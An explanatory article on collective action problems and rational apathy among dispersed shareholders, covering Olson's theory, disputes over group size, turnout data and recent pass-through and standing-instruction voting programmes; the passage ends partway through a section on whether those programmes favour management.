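# Rational apathy and collective action problems among dispersed principals

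## Why do large groups fail to act on an interest that all their members share?

A collective action problem arises when every member of a group would gain from a joint effort, yet each does better by leaving the effort to the others. Rational apathy is the same problem from the side of one member, who stays uninformed and does not act because the expected gain is smaller than the cost. Both matter most where many people depend on an agent who needs monitoring. Scholars have found such situations among voters, taxpayers and union members, but have studied them most closely among the small shareholders of large companies, where both the gain and the cost are in dollars.

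Suppose a company has a million owners with 100 shares each. Its chief executive takes the company's aircraft on holiday and buys supplies from his brother at twice the market price, which will cost the company $20 million by the end of his contract, or $20 per owner. To stop him, an owner would have to work through the accounts, find the evidence, write to the other 999,999 owners and persuade enough of them to elect new directors. Say this costs $2 million. The campaign would save the owners ten times its cost, but the one who paid for it would save only $20 and end up $1,999,980 out of pocket. So nobody starts the campaign, and the losses continue.

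Each owner here is a principal, a person on whose behalf someone else acts, and the chief executive is the agent, who acts for them. Monitoring means finding out what an agent does and responding to it. The owners are dispersed principals because there are many of them, each with a small stake and no easy way to act together. Honest management would be a public good for them, a benefit to everyone in the group, including those who did not contribute to it. An owner who enjoys that benefit while leaving others to provide it is free-riding.

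In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) defined a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the other members of a group. The same good can therefore be public for one group and private for another. A parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private one for those who must buy a seat in the stands. Similarly, a rise in a company's value is a public good for its shareholders, though outsiders get nothing. Economists since Paul Samuelson have usually added a second condition, non-rivalry, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* lists both conditions. Olson's definition does not require non-rivalry, and much of the later dispute over his theory concerns that choice.

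### Olson's argument

Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it together, even if they are rational and agree perfectly about what they want. Social scientists had commonly assumed that such a group would act on its shared interest much as a single person acts on his own.

Let V be the gain to the whole group, F the fraction of it that one member receives, and C the total cost of obtaining it. A member who pays the whole cost alone ends up with FV − C. He will do so only if FV is greater than C, which means F must be greater than C/V. In the company above, C/V is one tenth, so an owner would need more than a tenth of the shares to profit from campaigning alone. The table keeps the gain at $20 million and the cost at $2 million and changes only the number of members, who all have equal shares.

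| Members | Fraction F | One member's gain, FV | Result of paying alone | Members needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | $4 million | gain of $2 million | 1 |
| 500 | 0.2% | $40,000 | loss of $1.96 million | 50 |
| 5 million | 0.00002% | $4 | loss of $1,999,996 | 500,000 |

In the group of five, any member would act even if the other four gave nothing. In the group of 500, fifty members could break even together, and fifty people can meet in a room, but half a million cannot. A letter and a telephone call to each of the half million would cost most of the $4 that each stands to gain, on top of C. Olson counted this cost of organising as a separate obstacle that grows with the number of members, along with each member's shrinking fraction of the benefit and the growing difficulty of assembling a subset large enough to profit.

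Even the small group buys too little. A member who receives a fifth of the gain stops spending when his last dollar brings the group $5, and so brings him $1, whereas the group would want to continue until the last dollar brought in $1. Unequal stakes reduce this shortfall but divide the bill disproportionately. If one member holds 40 percent and another 30 percent, the larger spends until a dollar yields the group $2.50. The smaller would want $3.33 for his dollar, so he pays nothing and enjoys what the other has bought. Olson called this a tendency toward "exploitation" of the great by the small. He conceded that the tendency is weaker when a member who has already paid a lot values his remaining money more. He thought bargaining would usually lead to much the same result, because the larger member would lose more than the smaller one if he bought less, and so cannot credibly threaten to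 do it.

Members of a large association may foresee that it will collapse if everyone stops paying, but this gives no single member a reason to pay. One lapsed subscription does not noticeably raise anyone else's burden, so nobody reacts to it. Olson compared this to a competitive market. Every wheat farmer knows that the price falls if all farmers grow more, but each grows more anyway, since no other farmer will notice his extra sacks or change plans because of them.

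Olson also held that large groups can fail to act even when their members are unselfish. He argued that an unselfish farmer would not cut his crop to raise the price for others, because the sacrifice would bring nobody a perceptible benefit. This step is weaker than the rest of his argument. If a sacrifice raises the income of five million farmers by a hundredth of a cent each, none of them notices, but the total is $500, and a farmer who cares about the others can reasonably count it. Olson's theory is most secure where most members mainly weigh their own gain, as seems likely when each has only $20 at stake in how a company is run.

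Olson sorted groups by the effect of a single contribution, and only indirectly by size. In a privileged group, at least one member would gain from the good even after paying its whole cost, so the good will probably be provided without any organisation. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough that members notice who contributes, and they may or may not bargain their way to an agreement. In a latent group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and Olson expected such a group not to act unless its members had some incentive besides the public good itself.

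Olson argued that members of a large group need a selective incentive to act on their shared interest: a reward or penalty that falls on individuals according to whether they contribute. Taxes are the plainest example, since Olson pointed out that no major modern state has supported itself through voluntary payments, even with patriotism and a common culture to draw on. A trade union can require membership as a condition of the job, and an association can sell its members something they could not get as cheaply elsewhere. Olson held that large lobbies in general get their members through such side activities, and that their political influence is a by-product. Friendship and disgrace are also selective incentives, but they work mostly among people who meet face to face. A large group can still use them if it is a federation of small groups, such as a national union made up of local unions.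 The central organization provides services to each small group, which in return presses its own members to contribute.

### Do larger groups really do worse?

Olson's evidence was thin. He cited John James's study of a large bank, where subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14, and counts in which United States Senate subcommittees averaged 5.4 members. These figures show that people who want decisions appoint small committees, but they are weak evidence on whether five million people with a common grievance do less about it than five thousand.

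Sociologists who counted protests found that larger groups were more likely to act. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) cites Spilerman's finding that the black riots of the 1960s were more likely in cities with larger black populations, and a similar finding that campus demonstrations were more likely where there were more students. Both findings concern whether any action occurred. A large group can produce more action in total while a smaller proportion of its members takes part, and much of the dispute over group size depends on which of these is being measured.

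Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, disputed the premise that each member gets less of the benefit as a group grows. The premise holds when members must divide the benefit, as a cartel divides a fixed volume of sales, but not when one member's share leaves no less for the others, as with clean air or a repealed law. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, summarize the view that has prevailed since, which is that each person contributes less as the group grows, but total contributions rise if the good is purely public and fall if it is purely private.

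Oliver and Marwell extended this reasoning to cost. Suppose a university department shares computer terminals, and half its members want to work at any one time. A department of 10 then needs 5 terminals and one of 100 needs 50. A professor who buys a $500 terminal improves her access by a tenth in the small department and a hundredth in the large one, so she would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and more than $50,000 in the large one. Olson's conclusion holds here because the cost rises with the number of users. Most political goods are different, since lobbying for a tax exemption costs about the same whether one firm benefits or a thousand.

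When the cost of a shared good is fixed, a larger group is more likely to include someone who will pay all of it. If one computer user in a hundred is willing and able to pay for a network connection, the chance that an installation with n users includes such a person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 percent with 10 users, 63 percent with 100 and near certainty with 1,000. For the same reason, somebody nearly always telephones the power company after a blackout. Larger groups may even need fewer contributors. In one of Oliver and Marwell's examples, users willing to give $5 on average pool their money for a $125 program. Covering the price takes at least 20 people in a group of 100 but only 16 in a group of 10,000, because the most generous members of the larger group would give more.

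Olson had anticipated part of this. In a footnote he conceded that a large group would still get some of a good if it was so cheap that one person would buy it alone and its cost stayed constant as millions joined. He called the case empirically trivial and said the group would get only a minute fraction of what it ought to have. Oliver and Marwell accept that nobody provides a good that costs more than any member is willing or able to pay, but they attribute that failure to the good's cost rather than the group's size.

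Much of the disagreement disappears for shareholders, because the $20 million that an honest manager would save is money that the owners divide in proportion to their shares. Splitting the same company among more owners leaves V and C unchanged and reduces every F, and Chamberlin and Olson agree about that case. The point about fixed costs still holds, however, and it can help shareholders, since a million owners are more likely than fifty to include someone who enjoys reading annual reports or a fund with a tenth of the shares.

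Esteban and Ray changed two other premises. Olson's group faces no rival, and each further unit of effort costs its members as much as the last. In their model groups compete, and effort becomes dearer the more of it a person has already given, as it does when people give their time. A simplified version with two groups shows what follows. Let the groups spend total efforts A and B, let group A's chance of winning be A/(A + B), and let its N members divide a prize of V equally. One more unit of effort is then worth (V/N) × B/(A + B)² to the member who makes it, and he stops when this equals the cost of that unit. Take B as given:

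- If each unit costs a constant amount, a larger N lowers the left side, and A falls. This is Olson's result.
- If a member's total cost grows as the square of his effort, his last unit costs A/N (up to a constant), N cancels out, and size makes no difference.
- If it grows as the cube, the last unit costs (A/N)², and A rises with N.

In the full model, if each member's cost rises at least as fast as the square of their contribution, the larger group is at least as likely to win, even if its members must divide the whole prize. If costs rise more slowly, the larger group can still be more likely to win, provided enough of the prize is public.

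The result assumes that the first unit of effort is no burden, so everyone gives at least a little, and that efforts add up across members. Watching a company fits neither condition well. An owner must spend an hour or two before she knows anything worth acting on, and a million owners who each spend ten minutes on the same report do not together produce an audit. The model suits a letter-writing campaign or a street protest better. But like the groups in the model, shareholders have a rival. Vilfredo Pareto, whom Esteban and Ray quote, observed that a man who stands to gain a thousand francs will fight hard, while a thousand people who would each lose one franc resist weakly. The chief executive with the aircraft is in the position of the man who stands to gain.

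Field evidence is mixed as well. Agrawal and Goyal (2001), in *Group Size and Collective Action*, compared 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard their community forests. Medium-sized villages guarded their forests much better than small or large ones. This fits neither Olson's rule nor its reverse, since both predict a steady trend with group size, though 21 cases from one region cannot settle the matter.

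The best-known cases of groups that do organise are in the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which describes farmers and fishers who have managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, no household may send more cows to the common meadow than it can feed through the winter. Around Valencia, irrigators elect officials who patrol the canals and fine those who take water out of turn. These cases count against the premise that members cannot change the rules and must act separately until an outside authority intervenes. The farmers write the rules themselves, supply their own selective incentives, and monitor one another with little effort, because those waiting for their turn at the water are already watching their neighbours. But Ostrom studied only resources shared by 50 to 15,000 people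 who depend on them for a living. Shareholders who own 100 shares each do not know one another, have little at stake, and can sell within seconds.

### Owners and managers of a listed company

Olson applied his theory to shareholders. He observed that they have the legal power to dismiss the management, and that as a group they have every reason to use it on a manager who serves himself. But a typical shareholder with a tiny fraction of the stock has no incentive to challenge the managers, "however inept or corrupt" they may be. Olson noted as an exception that most attempts to overthrow a management come from people who want to take it over themselves, and so expect a gain they need not share.

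The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means had described the outcome a generation earlier in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which Olson cites. As American companies grew and their shares spread among more owners, the shareholders kept the risk and the claim to the profits, while power over the business passed to managers who owned very little of it. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership and control. Olson offered a reason why the owners do not take the power back.

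They can do so by voting. A share in a company listed on a stock exchange carries a claim to dividends and usually one vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than running the business themselves, and the board appoints the chief executive, sets his pay and can dismiss him. The election takes place at the annual meeting, where shareholders also approve the choice of auditor, cast an advisory vote on executive pay when it is on the agenda, and vote on any shareholder proposals.

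Few shareholders attend a company's meeting in person. Before the meeting, the company sends out a proxy statement, which describes the candidates and the questions, and each shareholder can instruct someone else to cast his votes, which is called proxy voting. A retail investor, meaning an individual who owns shares or fund units in his or her own name or through a broker, usually gets the papers from the broker and returns instructions the same way. The meeting is valid only if enough shares take part, normally a majority of the votes. In Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest American companies, the default rule is that the candidates for director with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate needs only one vote, though many large companies have adopted a stricter majority rule. The board normally picks the candidates and sends out its papers at the company's expense, while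 a challenger pays for a rival campaign and recovers the money, if at all, only after winning or settling. Most of the $2 million in the example would go toward such a campaign.

Many individuals now own shares only through an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies, in proportion to each company's size. The fund is an institutional investor, meaning that it invests other people's money. Its investors own units of the fund, the fund owns the shares, and the fund's manager normally decides how to vote them.

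## Is it rational for a small shareholder not to vote, and how many do not?

An individual who owns shares directly must decide every year whether to read the proxy statement and send in her voting instructions. The argument that she should not bother has four premises:

- Her vote matters only if it is pivotal, which means that the result would be different without it.
- If it is pivotal, she still receives only her own fraction of the gain.
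- Learning about a question and voting on it costs her as much with 100 shares as with a million.
- She votes only to increase her own wealth.

As in Olson's argument, a small shareholder receives a fraction F of the total gain V. Let P be the chance that her vote is pivotal and c her cost of learning about the issue and voting. On these premises, she votes with care only if P × F × V is greater than c.

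A shareholder with $10,000 of stock in a $50 billion company owns one five-millionth of it. If a vote will decide a question worth $1 billion to all shareholders, the better result would bring her $200. If her vote has one chance in a thousand of deciding the result, it is worth 20 cents to her. At $30 an hour, that pays for 24 seconds of her time, and a large company's proxy statement can be more than a hundred pages long.

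One in a thousand is far too high for a company of this size. Suppose it has 500 million shares at $100 each, and the other shareholders cast 375 million votes. She can predict only that between 40 and 60 percent of those votes will favour the proposal, with every result in that range equally likely. The number in favour could then fall anywhere in a range of 75 million. Her 100 shares change the result only if that number would otherwise be within 50 votes of a majority. The chance of that is about one in 1.5 million, so her vote is worth roughly a seventy-fifth of a cent.

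A larger stake raises both F and P, so the value of a vote grows with the square of the stake, while the effort of reading stays the same. A fund with 1 percent of this company would gain $10 million from the better result and has about a one in 30 chance of deciding the vote. Its vote is worth about $333,000, enough to pay for an analyst. Our shareholder's $10,000 would also give her a more valuable vote in a smaller company. If she had put it into a company worth $50 million, and the question were worth $1 million, she would still stand to gain $200, but her chance of being pivotal would be one in 1,500 and her vote would be worth 13 cents.

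Reading the papers is worth even less than these sums suggest, because a shareholder can vote without reading them. If voting with the board is the better choice nine times in ten, reading improves her vote only one time in ten. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of casting the deciding vote, that improvement is worth a few cents.

### Apathy, free-riding and abstention

The economist Anthony Downs made this argument about political elections in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). He reasoned that a citizen has little reason to gather political information when his vote will almost certainly not decide who governs, even if he cares a great deal about the result. The law professor Robert Clark applied this argument to shareholders in a 1979 article on vote buying. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel developed it in *Voting in Corporate Law* (1983), where they expected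 votes to matter mainly when someone buys enough shares to take control. Black (1990), in *Shareholder Passivity Reexamined*, called this view the "passivity story" and observed that academics and regulators had widely accepted it. The record seemed to support it, since shareholders fought for control of the board in perhaps three cases out of a thousand and won about a quarter of those fights.

Apathy, free-riding and abstention often occur together but are distinct. An apathetic shareholder does not learn about the question, though she may still vote by a rule of thumb such as siding with management. A free-rider leaves the work to others and may be well informed. An abstainer does not vote, whatever her knowledge or reasons. A remedy for one may not fix the others. A website that records a vote in ten seconds reduces abstention, but it gives shareholders no reason to study the accounts,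 and it may simply add votes that follow the board's recommendation.

### Did the law make shareholders passive?

Black accepted that many small shareholders would remain uninformed, but denied that the same incentives explained the passivity of large ones. By 1990 a limited number of institutional investors owned a sizeable percentage of most public companies, so a theory that assumed thousands of anonymous owners was out of date. These institutions could also spread their costs, because a pension fund that has worked out its case against a particular takeover defence can put the same case to every company in its portfolio that uses it. Black therefore expected shareholders to do better on questions common to many companies than on problems specific to one.

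Black thought institutions were held back largely by the accumulated weight of legal rules. Under 1990 law, an investor who passed 5 percent of a company had to make public disclosures, and one who passed 10 percent could have to give up profits from short-term trading. Many companies had a poison pill, which makes it ruinously expensive to cross an ownership threshold, often 10 to 15 percent, without the board's consent. The rules generally treated shareholders who acted together as one large holder, so a group that formed to share costs took on new ones. Black thought an institution could overcome almost any one of these obstacles. But the rules were vague, companies could sue, and a fund manager who misjudged the rules was personally liable, while the fund's investors kept most of any gain.

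Black named two further causes. Managers mostly decided what shareholders voted on and when, and many institutions had conflicts of interest that led them to vote with management even on proposals likely to lower the share price. He concluded that shareholder monitoring was "an idea that hasn't been tried, rather than an idea that has failed."

This is a good objection to explaining all shareholder passivity by small stakes, but it explains little about why the individual in the example does not vote. No securities rule prevents the owner of $10,000 in shares from returning a proxy card, and repealing every rule on Black's list would leave her vote worth the same fraction of a cent.

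### How many shares go unvoted?

Most turnout figures come from Broadridge, a company that processes votes for more than 1,000 American brokers and custodian banks. According to Broadridge's *ProxyPulse*, retail investors voted 28 percent of their shares at annual meetings in the first half of 2025, and institutional investors voted 76.6 percent. The table also covers the four preceding years and the 2018 season, for which ThinkAdvisor (2018) reported Broadridge's figures.

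| Season | Retail shares voted | Institutional shares voted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 28% | 91% |
| 2021 | 30.1% | 83.0% |
| 2022 | 29.4% | 82.2% |
| 2023 | 29.6% | 80.1% |
| 2024 | 29.8% | 77.8% |
| 2025 | 28.0% | 76.6% |

Retail turnout has barely changed, while institutional turnout has fallen by about 14 points since 2018. Broadridge attributes the recent decline mainly to smaller institutions, particularly at small companies. In 2025 retail accounts held 29 percent of the shares in these data but, at the turnout rates above, cast about 13 percent of the votes.

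These are percentages of shares, not people. Investors with larger holdings are more likely to vote, so the proportion of individuals who vote must be lower than 28 percent. Broadridge classifies accounts as retail or institutional by how they receive their papers and submit their votes, so the line between the groups is approximate.

*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports Broadridge's finding that retail investors owned 6 billion more shares in 2026 than a year earlier and voted 2 billion more. A third of the added shares is slightly above the old rate, so turnout may have risen slightly, but the figures are too rounded to be sure. The average quorum, meaning the proportion of shares present at the meeting, was much higher, at 84 percent in 2026, according to Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings*. Quorum overstates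 voting because a broker may vote a silent customer's shares on routine matters such as the choice of auditor, and those shares then count as present for the whole meeting. Broadridge also reports that shareholders cast more than 96 percent of the voted shares electronically, so for most of those who vote, the main effort is now in learning how to vote rather than in submitting the vote.

### Why does anyone vote at all?

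If a vote is worth a seventy-fifth of a cent, turnout of 28 percent is harder to explain than the abstention of the rest. Using a nearly complete set of American ownership and voting records, Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2022) found in *Retail shareholder participation in the proxy process* that turnout rises with the size of the holding and the expected benefit of winning, and falls as voting becomes more costly. Zachariadis, Cvijanovic and Groen-Xu, in a study of abstention described below, note that retail investors also vote more in smaller companies, where a vote is more likely to be pivotal.

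The calculation therefore predicts the direction of these effects correctly, but not the level of voting. Brav and colleagues found that some shareholders vote even when they have a negligible chance of affecting the result. They interpret this as evidence of "consumption benefits", meaning that people get something from the act of voting itself. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook had added such a term, D, to the theory of political elections in 1968. With D included, a shareholder votes if P × F × V + D > c. D might be a sense of duty or the satisfaction of expressing disapproval of an executive's pay. It does not depend on whether the vote is decisive, so a few dollars' worth is enough to get someone to vote. The explanation's weakness is that a large enough D can account for any turnout.

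The evidence suggests that expressive voters are somewhat careful, even though D rewards voting rather than studying. Brav and colleagues found that retail investors who vote punish the management of companies that have performed badly. An earlier draft of their paper, *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, used records from 2015 to 2017 and reported that investors were more likely to vote on shares that had done poorly, and when the ballot included a contested proposal. Retail voters also do not simply side with the board. In 2025 they gave executive pay packages 82.7 percent support, against 88.5 percent from institutions, in Broadridge's data. But responding to poor performance may take little study, since an investor can see a fall in the share price without opening the proxy statement.

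Retail votes matter in aggregate, although hardly any single vote does. In the same draft, retail investors affected the outcome of as many proposals as the three largest fund managers did, despite lower turnout and less uniform voting. Turnout is therefore a public good, because each voter contributes a tiny part of an influence that all of them share.

Some legal scholars expect online forums to solve the problem, since investors who once could not find one another can now share research and agree on a common position with almost no effort or expense. In January 2021 members of a Reddit forum bought shares of the video game retailer GameStop together and drove up the price. That episode shows that large numbers of strangers can act at the same time, but each of them bought in the hope of a profit that he would keep, and a vote brings no such private return. If a forum persuades 100,000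 people to vote as a bloc, they may well decide the result, yet any one member can skip the vote and get the same benefit. Forums do reduce c, because one member's reading serves everyone, and they may raise D, because members praise those who take part. This reproduces some of the social pressure of Olson's small groups, though an anonymous member can easily claim a vote he never cast.

### When the majority stays at home

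Low turnout does more harm when abstainers and voters want different things. Zachariadis, Cvijanovic and Groen-Xu (2020), in *Freeriders and Underdogs*, argue that abstention is lopsided. They divide shareholders into regular voters (company insiders and mutual funds), who always vote, and discretionary voters (everyone else, including hedge funds and individuals), who vote only if the benefit of winning times the chance of being pivotal exceeds the cost. Discretionary voters know how the regular voters lean but can only estimate how opinion divides among themselves.

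Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. Regular voters own 400 of them, and cast 300 for a proposal and 100 against. The other 600 shares belong to discretionary voters with one share each, of whom 250 favour the proposal and 350 oppose it. If everyone voted, the proposal would pass by 550 to 450. But its supporters start with a lead of 200 votes and expect to win without effort, so they tend to free-ride. Its opponents, the underdogs, will lose unless they turn out. Opponents also think a close vote more likely than supporters do. Given the lead, the vote can be close only if most discretionary voters are opponents, and an opponent treats her own view as some evidence that others share it.

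Now let voting become cheaper in two steps. The turnout rates below are illustrative, but they follow the order that the model predicts.

| Cost of voting | Opponents who vote | Supporters who vote | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 175 of 350 | none | 300 | 275 | passes |
| Lower | 210 of 350 | none | 300 | 310 | fails |
| Very low | 350 of 350 | 200 of 250 | 500 | 450 | passes |

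When voting first becomes easier, only opponents, who are the minority, start to vote, and they win. Supporters vote again only once voting is easy enough, or the race close enough, to be worth the effort. Making voting easier can therefore raise the chance that the result goes against the majority before lowering it.

Zachariadis and colleagues collected 65,022 proposals at American companies from 2003 to 2020, excluding director elections and routine business. They subtracted the votes of funds and insiders from the totals and treated the remainder as discretionary. On average, discretionary voters cast 24 percent of their shares in the United States and 5 percent in a sample of 93 other countries. The American figure is close to Broadridge's 28 percent but covers a different population, which includes hedge funds and other institutions. It is also rough. Funds and insiders held about half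 the shares on average, and total turnout was 72 percent, which would put discretionary turnout nearer 42 percent. The gap of about 18 points is wide, although an average of separate rates need not match a rate computed from averages.

Nobody can observe how abstainers would have voted, so the three researchers used the model to estimate it. They grouped similar proposals and searched for the preferences, benefits and costs that best reproduced the average and the spread of the votes in each group. They estimate that underdogs cast 65 percent of their votes and free-riders 2 percent, and that free-riders do not vote at all in about four out of five cases. They also estimate that the minority preference has about a 14 percent chance of winning in the United States and 11 percent elsewhere. For management's restructuring proposals in the United States, the chance rises to 26 percent.

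The 14 percent is a model estimate and should be treated with more caution than a count. It is based on 22,520 proposals, about a third of the sample, because the researchers dropped cases in which regular voters could decide the result alone and cases that no version of the model fitted. They also assumed that insiders always vote with management.

The estimates also imply implausibly large gains for small investors in very large companies. On average, the ratio of the benefit of winning to the cost of voting is 0.36 times the number of holders. With 1,000 equal holders, someone whose vote takes a dollar's worth of time must gain $360 from winning, which is believable on a $10,000 stake. In the $50 billion company, which has five million such holders, she would have to gain $1.8 million. The strategic account is therefore more convincing for hedge funds and shareholders in small companies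 than for individuals with a few shares in a giant one, who probably vote more out of duty and habit.

Zachariadis and colleagues use the model to calculate that making voting easier would bring results closer to the majority preference on restructurings and board composition, but further from it in advisory votes on executive pay and in shareholder proposals about pay or voting rules. They add that a minority victory can be the better outcome. If opponents of a proposal care twice as much about it as supporters do, total benefit is higher when the opponents win, as long as they hold more than a third of the votes.

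## Does making voting easier bring small investors back?

If small shareholders don't vote because it takes more time than it is worth, an obvious remedy is to make voting quicker. Instead of reading a hundred-page proxy statement before each meeting, investors can make a single choice that determines how their shares are voted at many meetings. Fund managers now offer this option to people who own shares through index funds, and since 2025 a few large companies have offered it to people who own shares directly.

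### Choosing a voting policy for an index fund

Under pass-through voting, an index fund is still the legal shareholder and its manager still casts the votes, but the manager agrees to vote part of the shares as the fund's investors direct. Suppose a fund owns 10 million shares of a company and the fund's manager supports the chief executive's pay. If investors who own 6 percent of the fund have chosen a voting policy that opposes the pay, the fund casts 9.4 million votes for it and 600,000 against.

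The investors pick a voting policy rather than vote on pay directly. The policy is a set of rules for directors' elections, pay and other recurring questions, and it applies at every company in the fund. Vanguard (2026), one of the three largest index fund managers, lists five policies for 2026. One follows each company's board, and another follows the fund's own policy. Two come from proxy advisers, firms that sell voting recommendations. Egan-Jones's policy puts financial returns first, while Glass Lewis's gives more weight to environmental and social questions. The fifth, mirror voting, splits the investor's votes in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes.

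The three largest managers started with different customers. BlackRock began in 2022 with pension funds and other institutions, the investors who needed the least help, since a pension fund with $500 million can pay someone to compare policies. It admitted individuals in 2024 through a pilot in one large S&P 500 fund. Vanguard began with individuals in 2023 and added retirement plans a year later. State Street opened its programme to individuals in 2023, with a choice of policies from the proxy adviser ISS, including one for Catholic investors and one for union pension funds.

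Choosing one voting policy for hundreds of companies takes far less time than voting in each, but spreading the same money across them also reduces the benefit of voting. In the earlier example, an investor with $10,000 in a single $50 billion company had a vote worth about a seventy-fifth of a cent. If she puts the same money into a fund that holds 500 such companies in equal amounts, she has $20 in each. Because the value of a vote grows with the square of the stake, each vote is worth 250,000 times less than before, and all 500 together are worth 500 times less. Half an hour spent comparing policies would cost her $15, far more than those votes are worth.

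Few eligible investors have taken part in Vanguard's voting programme. Vanguard counted 507,000 participants in 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier, but it had also opened the programme to many more people. About 22 million investors were eligible after the expansion (Vanguard, 2026), so about 2.3 percent took part. Participants' share of eligible assets barely changed, from 3.4 percent in the 2025 season (nearly $9 billion of $264 billion; Vanguard, 2025) to 3.8 percent in 2026 ($151 billion of roughly $4 trillion).

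According to Broadridge figures that Randall reports, more than 900 funds across the industry offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from about 400, and more than 400,000 shareholders had enrolled. Vanguard's own enrollment count is higher, probably because it also includes accounts that Broadridge cannot see.

Investors who do choose a voting policy differ in what they want. The table shows the policies that Vanguard's participants selected, weighted by assets. In 2025, Vanguard added the Egan-Jones and mirror policies and removed an option not to vote.

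| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones, wealth-focused | – | – | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis, environmental and social | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Mirror voting | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Not voting | 2% | 2% | – | – |

Some of the movement probably comes from the mix of funds, since the programme grew from a handful of funds to 32. In 2025, Vanguard found that 80 percent of investors in its environmental and social stock fund chose the Glass Lewis policy, more than four times the overall rate. The choice also varied by age in 2026, when 38 percent of investors under 30 with accounts at Vanguard chose the Glass Lewis policy, against 16 percent of those aged 62 to 80.

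A menu also divides a fund's votes, which gives the manager less reason to study the questions being voted on. In the earlier example, a fund with 1 percent of a company had a vote worth about $333,000. If its investors directed a quarter of those shares themselves, the manager's remaining block would be worth about $187,000. At an uptake of 3.8 percent, the block loses only about 7 percent of its value, so the problem would become serious only if many more investors used pass-through voting.

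### Standing instructions from people who own shares directly

Kastiel and Nili (2016), in *In Search of the "Absent" Shareholders*, proposed a similar menu for people who hold shares through a broker. They argued that both rational apathy and what they called behavioural apathy keep these investors from voting. Behavioural apathy affects people who cannot cope with the amount of information and so do not vote even when it would be worth their while. A reminder might help with behavioural apathy, but a remedy for both must also reduce the work of voting.

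Kastiel and Nili proposed that when an investor logs in to her brokerage account, she would see a window offering short-cuts for voting her shares. She could tell the broker to vote with management, with a named large shareholder such as Fidelity, with the majority of other shareholders, or as a proxy adviser recommends. She would choose once whom to follow instead of judging every question herself. Kastiel and Nili left it to regulators to decide whether she could close the window without answering and how long her choice would last. A longer-lasting choice saves more effort but is more likely to go out of date.

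They expected an opt-in system to raise turnout less than an opt-out one, since many people put off any choice they can. In reply to the objection that an opt-out system forces people to vote, they said the window could include a box for those who never want to see it again.

Kastiel and Nili's case rested partly on how unvoted shares affect the result. Suppose a shareholder with 30 percent of a company opposes a proposal that needs a majority of all shares. If holders of another 15 percent do not vote, the proposal needs 91 percent of the remaining 55 percent to pass. If everyone votes, it needs about 72 percent of the remaining 70 percent. They also found that the proportion of unvoted shares at S&P 500 companies rose from 15.2 percent in 2008 to 21.7 percent in 2015. They attributed part of the rise to rules that increasingly stopped brokers from voting the shares of customers who gave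 no instructions, which exposed apathy that already existed.

The idea was older than their article. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, asked for comments on "client directed voting" in 2010, as the law firm Skadden notes. But SEC rules generally limit a proxy to a single meeting. In September 2025 ExxonMobil obtained a no-action letter, in which SEC staff say they will not recommend enforcement against a particular plan, though such a letter does not bind a court.

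Unlike Kastiel and Nili's plan, ExxonMobil's is run by the company, and every standing instruction is to vote as the board recommends. Mondaq's *Retail Shareholder Voting Automation* describes the terms. A retail investor can apply the instruction to all matters, or to all except contested director elections and mergers, acquisitions or divestitures that need shareholder approval. She still receives the proxy papers for each meeting and can override the instruction on any proposal. ExxonMobil reminds her once a year that she is enrolled, and she can cancel for later meetings at no cost.

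A year later the staff cleared programmes at two more companies, on broader terms.

| Company | Staff letter | How shareholders can enrol | Can other companies rely on the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | September 15, 2025 | By accepting the company's invitation | Not stated |
| Goldman Sachs | September 28, 2026 | Also before the proxy statement for a meeting is out; current employees through an internal system | Not stated |
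| Tesla | September 29, 2026 | At any time between meetings, including through a website shared by several companies | Yes |

Goldman's employees are unusual small shareholders because the agent they are supposed to watch is also their employer. Current employees and former partners held more than 7.6 percent of the bank's stock, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Staff Grants Broad Relief For Board-Aligned Retail Shareholder Voting Programs* (2026). Mondaq's summary of the letter reports Goldman's assurance that enrolment will not affect anyone's pay or promotion.

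Tesla's terms let a voting instruction last longest. Mondaq's *Division Of Corporation Finance Issues Another Retail Voting Program No-Action Letter* explains that under these terms a company may keep an instruction in force for an investor who sells all her shares and later buys some again. A company may also invite only some of its retail shareholders. JPMorganChase says it adopted a board-aligned programme on November 30, 2026.

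SEC staff also allowed mutual funds to collect standing voting instructions for their own shareholder meetings. This is separate from pass-through voting, which covers votes at the companies a fund invests in. Dechert's *Directed Voting No-Action Relief for Registered Funds and BDCs* (2026) notes that these instructions cannot cover contested director elections, and that a fund's board must renew the programme at least every three years.

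### Lost votes or votes for management?

Companies describe these programmes as a way to recover votes that small investors don't cast. ExxonMobil's retail investors held nearly 40 percent of its shares and did not vote 75 percent of them, according to Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-Its-Kind Retail Voting Program* (2025), so they left about 30 percent of the company's shares unvoted. Tesla argued in its request that institutions already have services that vote their shares on advance instructions, while individuals do not, and called the result "retail disenfranchisement". Tesla also had a financial reason, as it had spent more than $2 million on firms that solicit retail votes for its last two annual meetings.

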